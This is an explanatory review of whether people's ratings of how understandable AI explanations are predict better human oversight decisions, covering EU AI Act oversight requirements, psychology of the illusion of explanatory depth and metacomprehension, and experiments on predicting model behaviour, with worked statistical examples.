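# Does rated understandability of explanations predict better human oversight decisions?

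## What is rated, what is decided, and how to compare them

In AI research, an explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output or how it works in general. It may be a heat map over an X-ray, a list of the factors that weighed most in a loan decision, or a few paragraphs of reasoning from a chatbot. One of the main reasons developers offer explanations is to support human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when needed, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

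Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking the people who read them. Rated understandability is a person's own report of how well an explanation lets them understand the system or one of its outputs. An oversight decision is a human judgement that checks the system by accepting or rejecting an output, locating an error, or predicting what the system will do. A rating takes seconds to collect, while a test of decisions needs cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong, and people willing to work through them. If ratings predicted decisions, developers could skip much of that testing.

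Explanations rated easier to understand may not lead to better oversight decisions, because an explanation can be easy to follow whether or not its answer is right. A puzzle that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave to people working with ChatGPT, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, can illustrate this. Someone puts one grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubles the amount on each following square, and the solver has to work out how many grains go on the last. A model might answer 2³⁶¹, explaining that a Go board has 19 × 19 = 361 squares and that the amount doubles at every square. A reviewer could follow each step, rightly rate the explanation as perfectly clear, and approve the wrong answer. The first square holds a single grain, which is 2⁰, so the last holds 2³⁶⁰, half as many as the model said.

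The question has some legal weight. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, current consolidated version) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system". Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias ("the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output"), interpret the output correctly, and decide to disregard or reverse it. These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product legislation in Annex I.

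The law calls for both understanding and cautious reliance, but how to test for either is unsettled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats both as parts of "effective" oversight that need clear standards. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, objects that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For a provider who has to show that overseers properly understand a system, a questionnaire will be by far the cheapest evidence to produce, and in the rice case it would have shown top scores.

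### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores or highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the extra income that would have got a refused loan approved. Example-based explanations show similar cases. A written rationale gives reasons for the answer in ordinary prose, as in the rice puzzle. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that feature attribution was the most common type of explanation, so much of the older evidence concerns highlights and scores rather than prose.

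Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output; some papers call this correctness or fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The rice explanation is very plausible, but it may not be faithful, because a model that arrived at 2³⁶¹ some other way and added the reasons afterwards could have written the same paragraph. Kim and colleagues treat a written explanation as a case for why the answer is correct, and make no assumption about whether it describes how the model got there.

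Reasoning traces can cause more confusion because they come before the answer and look like a record of the work. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite evidence that traces may not be faithful, and that a model can reach correct answers even when its trace makes no sense to a reader. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the trace. A user who rates "the model's reasoning" may therefore be rating a text that a separate process produced later.

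An answer can also be wrong even if its explanation is faithful. Such an explanation shows the mistake, so a reader with the right knowledge can find it. The error in the rice puzzle, for example, was visible to the reviewer.

### Five ratings

Studies ask people about understanding, helpfulness, satisfaction, trust and preference, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A rating of understanding records how far a person agrees with a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm", an item that Rong and colleagues quote from an earlier study. Helpfulness is how much the person thinks the explanation helped them in a task. Satisfaction is how content they are with the explanation itself, and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a standard questionnaire for measuring it. Trust is the person's stated willingness to believe or depend on the system. Some researchers also infer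 trust from how often people agree with the system's output, but that agreement is behaviour, so it counts here as a decision. Preference is which of two explanations the person chooses when shown both.

Understanding, trust and preference can differ in the same reader. Someone may trust a navigation app without knowing how it works, or understand a credit-scoring rule completely and distrust it for that reason. People also tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, as Kim and colleagues note from the psychological literature. Studies with good measures of decisions more often collect ratings of confidence or trust than of understanding. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Eight asked participants how confident they were, nine used some measure of trust, and only four asked about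 understanding. Much of the evidence on rated understandability therefore has to come from ratings of related qualities, such as trust and confidence. Whether the questionnaires behind any of these ratings have been validated is a separate question.

### Three tasks for an overseer

An overseer may have to catch errors, to rely on the system appropriately, or to predict its behaviour.

Catching an error means noticing that an output is wrong and, ideally, finding where. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Some experimenters use a narrower measure, described in Raees and Papangelis's review, to exclude cases in which the person and the AI merely happened to agree. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, then answer again. The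 experimenters count how often people whose first answer was wrong take up right advice, and how often people whose first answer was right keep it despite wrong advice. Reporting the two rates separately shows differences that a single reliance score would hide. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), non-experts on an art task took up right advice about 31% of the time and resisted wrong advice 67% of the time, while for professionals on a dermatology task the figures were 10% and 85%.

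Two common tests measure how well a person can predict a model's behaviour. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they predict its output for a changed version of that input. Suppose the rice puzzle is changed to use a chessboard, with 64 squares. A reviewer who understood the earlier explanation will expect the model to answer 2⁶⁴. If the explanation was faithful, the model will give that answer, but the correct answer is 2⁶³. The reviewer will have predicted the model's answer correctly without catching its error.

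*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason to expect this. They sorted the measures in 32 papers by what the person has to understand: the right answer to the task, the model's answer, or whether the model is wrong. They point out that most explanations are derived from the model's rule for turning inputs into outputs. Such an explanation can teach a person that rule, but the person also needs knowledge of the task to see where the rule goes wrong. The rice reviewer had to remember that doubling starts from 2⁰, because the model's explanation of itself would not have included that. If this argument is right, ratings of understanding are more likely to track how well people predict the model's answers than how well they detect its errors.

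Rong and colleagues say that perceived and actual understanding often differ. By their classification, 22 of the 97 papers they surveyed measured what people thought they understood and 25 tested what people actually understood, but only nine did both and could therefore compare the two.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides a widely used scheme for classifying such studies. Application-grounded evaluation has people do the real task, for example doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, often with lay people. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features they mention. The scheme sorts studies by realism but does not separate ratings from performance. Its human-grounded category includes both forward simulation and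 a test in which people pick the better of two explanations. The category also includes a reversed version of counterfactual simulation, in which the person says what change to the input would produce a given output.

### Accepting more and discriminating better

Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is the most common measure of human decisions made with AI; 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used it. But it can mislead badly when used to measure oversight.

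An overseer who is worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones can still make more correct decisions if the AI is usually right. Suppose overseer A accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, while overseer B accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Discrimination is the difference between these two rates, so A's is 10 percentage points and B's is 30. If the AI is right 80% of the time, A correctly accepts 72% of all answers (0.8 × 0.9) and correctly rejects another 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so 76% of A's decisions are correct. For B, the figures are 56% and 12%, or 68% in total. If the AI is right only half the time, 55% of A's decisions are correct and 65% of B's are.

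| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Discrimination | Score, AI right 80% | Score, AI right two thirds | Score, AI right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 76% | 67% | 55% |
| Overseer B | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 68% | 67% | 65% |
| Someone who accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80% | 67% | 50% |

In the bottom row, a person who approves every output without reading it outscores both overseers. The AI is right 80% of the time, so this person is too. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much accuracy depends on which answers people follow. When an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

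In general, if the AI is right with probability *p*, and a person accepts a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

If a more agreeable explanation raises both *a* and *b* by the same amount *t*, discrimination, *a* − *b*, does not change. Accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1) × *t*, which is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time. So if people rate an explanation highly and it merely makes them more accepting, ratings and accuracy will rise together, even though people get no better at checking the AI and accept more of its errors.

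*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this pattern with real people. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, but the second group accepted more of both the right advice (77.4%, against 67.8%) and the wrong advice (64.6%, against 56.2%). The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice was therefore only slightly larger in the second group, at 12.8 points against 11.6. If the AI had been right half the time and participants had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates, the accuracy gain would have been less than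 one point instead of five. Both groups also did worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

Other measures can separate the two effects. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the shortfall in people's decisions into a loss from following the AI too much or too little overall and a loss from failing to tell when to follow it. A reanalysis of an earlier experiment with this method found that heat maps and a plain statement of the model's accuracy led to similar losses of the first kind, but people who saw the accuracy figure were better at telling when to follow the AI. Accuracy scores alone would have shown that people did better with one display, but not why.

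### People, cases and designs

"Do ratings predict decisions?" is really a family of questions, because a study can compare people, cases or designs of explanation.

Comparing people means asking whether those who give higher ratings decide better. This matters to an organisation that wants to use self-reports to choose or train its overseers. But people differ in how readily they accept advice, which can affect both their ratings and their decisions. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants rated how related they felt to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust. Higher ratings correlated with higher accuracy (0.26), but also with more overreliance (0.22). Someone who looked only at accuracy would have taken the rating as a modest sign of good judgement. In the art task of *Measuring Human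 Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, participants who did better when the AI misled them did worse when it was right (a rank correlation of −0.42), as one would expect if people differed more in how much advice they accept than in how well they tell good advice from bad.

Comparing cases means asking whether a person decides better on the cases whose explanations they find clearer. If so, an overseer could treat a feeling of confusion as a reason to look again. But difficulty can confound this comparison, because easy problems tend to have clear explanations, and people tend to get them right with or without an explanation. It is therefore more informative to compare only cases where the AI is wrong, and see whether the errors people miss are the ones whose explanations they found clear, as in the rice example.

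Comparing designs means asking whether the kind of explanation people rate higher also leads them to better decisions. A developer choosing between two displays needs to know this, and it is the comparison best suited to experiments, because researchers can randomly assign designs to people but not ratings. The survey by Rong and colleagues gives some reason for caution, since it found that, compared with no explanation, explanations generally raised how well people thought they understood a model but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

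The three answers can differ, even within a single set of data. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the participants see a fluent design and half a terse one, and everyone rates clarity from 1 to 7. With the fluent design, half the people give a 5 and make 55% of their decisions correctly, while the other half give a 7 and get 65% right. With the terse design, half give a 3 and get 65% right, while the other half give a 5 and get 75% right. Within each design, people who rate clarity two points higher are ten percentage points more accurate, perhaps because they know the subject. Yet the fluent design, which has the higher average rating (6 against 4), has the lower average accuracy (60% against 70%). Across all participants, the correlation between rating and accuracy is zero. A researcher could therefore correctly report that higher ratings predict better decisions within each design,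 worse decisions when comparing the designs' averages, and neither when all participants are pooled.

Noise can also bring a correlation close to zero. A measure's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that is not random noise, and it tends to be low when each person judges only a handful of cases. If either the ratings or the decision scores have low reliability, a real relationship between them will look weaker than it is.

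## The feeling of understanding in psychology experiments

Psychologists compared people's sense of understanding with their actual understanding long before anyone asked for ratings of AI explanations. Their participants mostly judged how well they understood everyday devices and short texts, but the results suggest what to expect when people rate explanations of any kind.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

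Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University published the best-known demonstration in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. The instructions, reproduced in *Illusions of Explanatory Depth (IOED)*, told them to write "GAP" wherever they were unsure how the steps connected. They then rated their understanding again. Afterwards they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and gave another rating.

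People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Warning people about the test in advance made the drop smaller but did not remove it, according to their account, quoted in Skeptophilia's *the illusion of understanding* (2015). The gap between what people think they can explain and what they can explain varies a good deal by topic. In the survey behind *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, over 70% of respondents initially said they could explain climate change, but only 41% picked the accepted definition and explanation from three options each. Over 70% also said they could explain healthy nutrition, and at least 63% chose correctly.

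The illusion is strongest for causal mechanisms. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe it as absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and much weaker for facts and film plots. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four reasons that Rozenblit and Keil gave for the difference. People overestimate how much they will be able to recall of what they have seen. If they can name a device's main parts, they assume they know how those parts work. It is much harder to tell whether an explanation is complete than whether someone can name a capital city. Most people also get far more practice recalling facts than explaining mechanisms. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works.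 Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to pair it, not how short-range radio waves carry sound.

The drop shows that people overestimate their understanding, but the first ratings could still be informative. If people overrated every explanation by the same amount, the ratings would put the explanations in the right order, and a developer could use them to find the one people understood best.

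### Judging how well one has understood a text

Research on metacomprehension, people's judgement of their own comprehension, tests whether people's ratings correctly rank texts by how well they understood them. Each participant reads several texts, predicts their score on a test of each, and then takes the tests. The researchers correlate each person's predictions with that person's scores. This compares cases, in the terms of the previous section, not people or designs.

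Anja Prinz, an education researcher whom Hoffmann (2021) interviewed in *Self-regulated learning*, has pooled many of these experiments with Stefanie Golke and Jörg Wittwer. They found an average correlation of 0.24 when readers had no special help. Many of the experiments use a measure called gamma. A gamma of 0.24 means that when a reader predicts a higher score on one text than on another, the prediction is right about 62% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. A newer meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), also describes learners as "strikingly poor" at monitoring their comprehension.

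The baseline may be even lower for the kind of understanding an overseer needs. In 26 comparisons that Prinz and her colleagues pooled, the tests required readers to draw inferences or apply what they had read, instead of recalling details. Without help, the average correlation between readers' ratings and their performance was 0.14, which means the ratings put about 57% of pairs in the right order. Predicting how an AI system will respond to a changed input is closer to this kind of test than to recall. In a study of AI explanations, a correlation of 0.2 would therefore be about what people manage with ordinary texts, and 0.5 would be unusually good.

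Some simple techniques raised the average correlation in those comparisons to 0.41. Telling readers what kind of test to expect seemed to work best. In an experiment by Griffin and colleagues (2019), some students learned that the test would ask for inferences and saw sample questions. Their predictions matched their scores on inference questions better than their scores on memory questions. Other students expected a memory test, or knew only that there would be a test. Their predictions matched their memory scores better, so people who say they understand a text often seem to mean that they can remember it.

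Writing a summary or listing keywords also helped, but only when readers did it after a delay. Immediately after reading, they can still remember much of the wording, which makes the task easy whether or not they have grasped the argument. Delay alone did not help, and neither did merely thinking about the text. Two experiments in the analysis had readers explain the text to themselves while reading, and one found a clear benefit while the other found none. The effort of explaining may leave readers with too little attention to notice what they do not understand.

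The weak correlations could partly reflect how researchers measure them. *Metacomprehension*, a 2007 review, argues that the usual method may limit accuracy, and presents evidence that people can be highly accurate with a different one. But the problem also extends beyond texts. Janssen and Lazonder (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving*, pooled 35 studies and found that training and prompts improved people's judgements of their own problem-solving by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

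Choosing more able people does not guarantee better self-ratings either. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* reports a meta-analysis with 2,406 participants in which better learners were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember. They remembered more of the items they had expected to forget than weaker learners did.

### Easy reading and irrelevant detail

One explanation for these results is that people cannot observe their own comprehension directly, so they infer it from cues such as how familiar the topic is or how easily the text reads. Ease of reading is usually the better cue because it depends on the text itself, but a writer can make a text easier to read without giving readers what they need to judge it.

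Lisa Scharrer and colleagues (2017) gave lay people science articles written either for the public or for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them. Some of that confidence may have been justified, since they probably understood the popular articles better. But understanding a simplified account of a finding does not enable someone to judge whether the finding is true, and simplification often removes complications that would have made readers hesitate.

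Effort can mislead in the opposite direction. Schleinschok and colleagues (2017) found that the harder students had to work at a text, the worse they thought they had understood it, though effort barely predicted their test scores. Students who made a drawing of each passage had a better cue, because the quality of their drawings strongly predicted their scores.

Irrelevant scientific detail can also make an explanation more appealing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people how satisfying they found explanations of psychological findings. For example, people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble setting aside their own knowledge, while the bad one just restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants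 saw versions with a remark about brain scans and the frontal lobes that explained nothing further. The remark made the bad explanations considerably more satisfying to lay people and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts.

Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor (2016) found that the effect extends beyond neuroscience. People rated explanations in several sciences more highly when the explanations included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological finding. The added material is rather like a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but gives no new information.

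These experiments measured how satisfying or good the explanations seemed, and rated understandability may behave differently. Psychologists have more recently found that jargon, even made-up jargon, can make an incomplete explanation more satisfying to lay readers even as they report understanding it less. Readers seem to assume the unfamiliar terms fill the gaps. A developer who used satisfaction scores instead of ratings of understanding could therefore choose the explanation people found harder to follow.

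### Is the feeling of understanding a guide to truth?

The philosopher J. D. Trout drew a strong conclusion from the psychology of overconfidence in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People, including scientists, treat the sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct.
2. The sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. A correct theory can leave people baffled, and a false one can satisfy them.
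3. Two common biases help to produce it. Overconfidence makes people too sure of their judgements, and hindsight makes an outcome look as if it had been predictable all along. Neither depends on the explanation being true.
4. The history of science contains many false theories that gave their supporters a sense of understanding.
5. So the sense is a valid cue to real understanding only when the explanation is accurate.

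If Trout is right, the feeling of understanding is of little use to overseers, who usually don't yet know whether an explanation is accurate. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and uses Keil's experiments to suggest that this may be true of scientists too. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) argues that scientists' understanding may have gaps much like those of lay people, yet science still works.

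Stephen Grimm replies in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009) that an explanation tends to feel right when it fits what a person already believes about how the world works. A good fit is some evidence that the explanation is true, but only if those beliefs are mostly accurate. On this view, the false theories in Trout's fourth premise felt right because their supporters had mistaken background beliefs, which does not make the feeling useless to people with more accurate ones.

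Weisberg's results fit Grimm's account fairly well, because the experts knew enough to see that the brain scans were irrelevant. In the rice puzzle, a reviewer who forgets that doubling starts from 2⁰ will find the wrong explanation clear, while one who remembers may sense a mistake. But Trout's third premise still applies, because knowledge does not remove overconfidence. Together, the two arguments suggest giving more weight to a rating when independent evidence shows that the rater knows the subject.

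### From zippers to loan predictions

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, brought much of this psychology to AI researchers' attention. Chromik and colleagues then adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to explanations of a machine-learning model.

The participants played private lenders on a fictional website. A table showed 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red or blue shading showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the estimate from the average of 32%. The shading displayed feature attributions based on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a result among the factors that contributed to it. Participants could also load more loans or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

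Forty people took part over video with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. After exploring the explanations, they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved. They then answered eight questions. Six asked what the model would predict for a given borrower, and two asked which of three borrowers it would rate most or least risky. Finally, they saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage, and the crowd workers also rated it before seeing any explanations.

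| Average rating after | Moderated group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation lowered ratings in the moderated group, as it had in the original experiments. The crowd workers, who spent an average of 6.7 minutes on it compared with the moderated group's 10.9, hardly changed their ratings. More surprisingly, answering the questions did not significantly lower ratings in either group, but seeing their scores did in both. On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had before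 seeing any explanations.

So people's ratings fell only if they found out how they had done on the test. Comments from six participants who thought aloud suggest how the misunderstandings arose. Some remembered striking patterns, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high-risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk in medicine. A patient who learns that cholesterol contributed most to a predicted heart-attack risk may wrongly conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough to reduce that risk.

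The experiment is good evidence that people overestimate their understanding, but weaker evidence about whether ratings predict performance. The average rating could fall by a point even if the people who gave the highest ratings were the best at predicting the model. Everyone saw the explanations before the test, so the scores cannot show whether the explanations helped.

Real overseers also differ from these participants, who spent about half an hour on an unfamiliar task and received a fixed payment. An overseer may check hundreds of cases, learn how some of them turned out, and be held responsible for mistakes. One of Chromik and colleagues' participants expected to understand the model much better if they could do the task again, so repeated feedback might bring ratings closer to performance. But *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* describes mistaken judgements of learning that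 persisted despite feedback. Feedback at work is also often incomplete. For example, a lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Having something at stake could make an overseer check more carefully, or it could make following the AI seem safer. Experiments with zippers and short texts do not show which effect is stronger.

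## Experiments in predicting what a model will do

To find out whether ratings predict performance, researchers need to collect both from the same people. They also need a performance test that measures only knowledge of the model. Such a test is hard to build because people can score well without that knowledge. If the explanation stays on screen, they can work out the model's decision from it, for example by seeing that its word scores add up to "positive". If the model is usually right, they can also solve the task themselves and ignore the model.

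Hase and Bansal (2020) addressed both problems in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In their forward simulation test, they explained the model's outputs on one set of inputs and asked people to predict its outputs on another. They also chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so knowing the right answer did not help people predict the model's output. They then tested whether people's ratings of an explanation predicted how well it helped them. Researchers still use both forward and counterfactual simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for instance, applies counterfactual simulation to explanations written by language models.

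### People who say they understand

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled exactly how faithful the explanations were. Their 200 participants, all graduates recruited online, looked at charts of a wandering line and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each chart in class A or class B. The researchers had added a bump somewhere in each line, pointing up for class A and down for class B. The rest of the line had bumps of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot. A heatmap marked the stretch that decided the class, but participants still had to work out that the class depended on the bump's direction.

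The heatmap covered the right stretch exactly for one randomly chosen group. For three others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell in the right place. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the last 20 counted. Afterwards they rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, including one about whether they understood how the AI works.

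Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 51 participants who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 charts right, while many others did little better than guess. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right, so none of them could predict the AI reliably. Yet 40% and 37% of the people in those groups, nearly 40 in total, agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct heatmaps.

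Participants' descriptions of the AI suggest how this happened. When asked what pattern it used, 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps gave the right answer, peaks and valleys, as did 17 of the 51 whose heatmaps were 85% correct. Only four of 50 did so at 70%, and two of 48 at 55%. An off-centre heatmap still highlights something, such as a stretch where the line is rising, so a person can form a coherent but wrong idea of what the AI uses. Some people also predicted the AI well without naming the right pattern. Of the 23 good predictors in the fully correct group, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two reported none.

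The five ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), so participants seem to have based them all on one overall opinion. Averaged over the four groups, the ratings' correlations with accuracy were 0.24 at most. They ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, and most were close to zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings corresponded to accuracy only when explanations were fully correct, and even then mainly among people who predicted well. If so, ratings would be least useful when explanations are flawed, which is when overseers most need them, since they usually cannot check whether an explanation is faithful.

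### How much of the score was luck

The data support that conclusion less well than they seem to, because 20 predictions are not many. Someone who guesses on 20 charts will often score 8 or 12 instead of 10, and no rating can predict luck. If a person's true chance of a correct prediction is *p*, luck alone gives their score, as a proportion of 20, a variance of

*p* × (1 − *p*) / 20.

The variance that the researchers actually observed in a group is the square of the standard deviation of its scores. Reliability is the share of that variance that luck does not account for:

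reliability ≈ 1 − [*p* × (1 − *p*) / 20] ÷ SD².

In the 55% group, average accuracy was 0.525 and the standard deviation was 0.125. Luck alone would produce a variance of 0.525 × 0.475 / 20 = 0.0125, and the observed variance was 0.125² = 0.0156. Luck therefore accounts for about 80% of the variance between people in that group, so the reliability is about 0.2.

| Heatmap correctness | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Variance from luck | Observed variance | Reliability |
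|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 0.0107 | 0.0562 | 0.81 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 0.0117 | 0.0320 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 0.0124 | 0.0172 | 0.28 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.0156 | 0.20 |

The calculation treats everyone in a group as equally skilled, which slightly overstates the role of luck. Correcting for this multiplies each reliability by 20/19 and changes nothing important.

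Noise in the scores multiplies a correlation by roughly the square root of the scores' reliability. In the fully correct group that factor is 0.90, so the observed correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 correspond to underlying correlations of about 0.31 to 0.48. If the underlying correlations were the same in every group, noise would reduce them to 0.16–0.25 in the 70% group and 0.14–0.21 in the 55% group. With about 50 people per group, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.28, so the near-zero results in these two groups might well occur even if ratings were as informative as in the fully correct group. Baer and colleagues attribute a correlation of 0.22 between helpfulness and accuracy in the 55% group to sampling variability, but an equally strong underlying correlation would also produce a value of about that size.

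The 85% group is more informative because its scores are reliable enough that, if the link between ratings and skill were unchanged, the correlations should have been about 0.25 to 0.38. Helpfulness reached 0.25, but most of the other items were near zero. This is some evidence that a small loss of faithfulness can break the link. It isn't conclusive, given the margin of error and because real skill varied less in this group than in the fully correct one, which would lower the expected correlations further.

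The claim about good and poor predictors has the same weakness. When Baer and colleagues split the fully correct group at 80% accuracy, ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.21 to 0.33 in the upper subgroup and −0.15 to 0.10 in the lower. But the subgroups contained 23 and 28 people, and many in the lower one were close to guessing, so their scores differed largely by luck. Baer and colleagues advise caution about this split.

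The remaining evidence supports a modest link between ratings and prediction accuracy when the explanation is faithful. A correlation of 0.28 to 0.43 means that, of two people who saw correct heatmaps, the one who gave the higher rating was the better predictor roughly six times in ten. Readers' predictions of their own test scores on ordinary texts are about as accurate. To find out whether the link really disappears when explanations are poor, researchers would need far more predictions from each person. In the 70% group, raising reliability to 0.8 would take about 200 test charts instead of 20.

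More data would not fix the other problem, which is that too many people said they understood. In the groups with poor heatmaps, participants showed very little skill at predicting what the AI would do, yet around four in ten agreed that they knew how it worked. A provider who reported that figure as evidence of understanding would be wrong, however closely ratings and skill turned out to be correlated.

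### Explanations that seem clear

An overseer might still gain something by comparing explanations with each other and checking more closely the cases where the explanation seemed poor. In an experiment that bears directly on this, Hase and Bansal had 32 students, all with some training in statistics or computer science, complete 39 tests between them. Some students predicted whether a model would call a film review positive or negative, and others whether a model would put a person's income above $50,000, given facts such as those in a census record.

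In the counterfactual test, students saw the correct label for each original input as well as the model's prediction. They went through the items first without explanations and then with them. The second time, they also answered the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for incomes (95% confidence intervals). Both intervals include zero, so the data provide no evidence that ratings predict accuracy.

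However, the experiment is compatible with ratings that are quite informative, useless or somewhat misleading, and Hase and Bansal say that "we have not shown that there is no association". At the top of the range for film reviews, students would be about 15 points more accurate after an explanation they rated 6 than after one they rated 3, which is more than any type of explanation in the experiment added to average accuracy. At the bottom of the range, they would be about nine points less accurate.

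To show that no worthwhile link exists, researchers have to decide in advance on the smallest link that would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a link that large. Baer and colleagues did this for a different comparison, setting a limit of ten percentage points and ruling out a loss of accuracy that large between the 70% and 55% heatmaps. Hase and Bansal had too few students to do the same for ratings.

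They also adjusted the ratings because some students rate everything higher than others do. For film reviews, rating an explanation one standard deviation above the student's own average was associated with a change in accuracy of −3.9 to +12.2 points. This analysis comes closest to testing whether a person's own sense of confusion is a useful warning. The result leans towards yes, but the range is so wide that the answer could easily be no.

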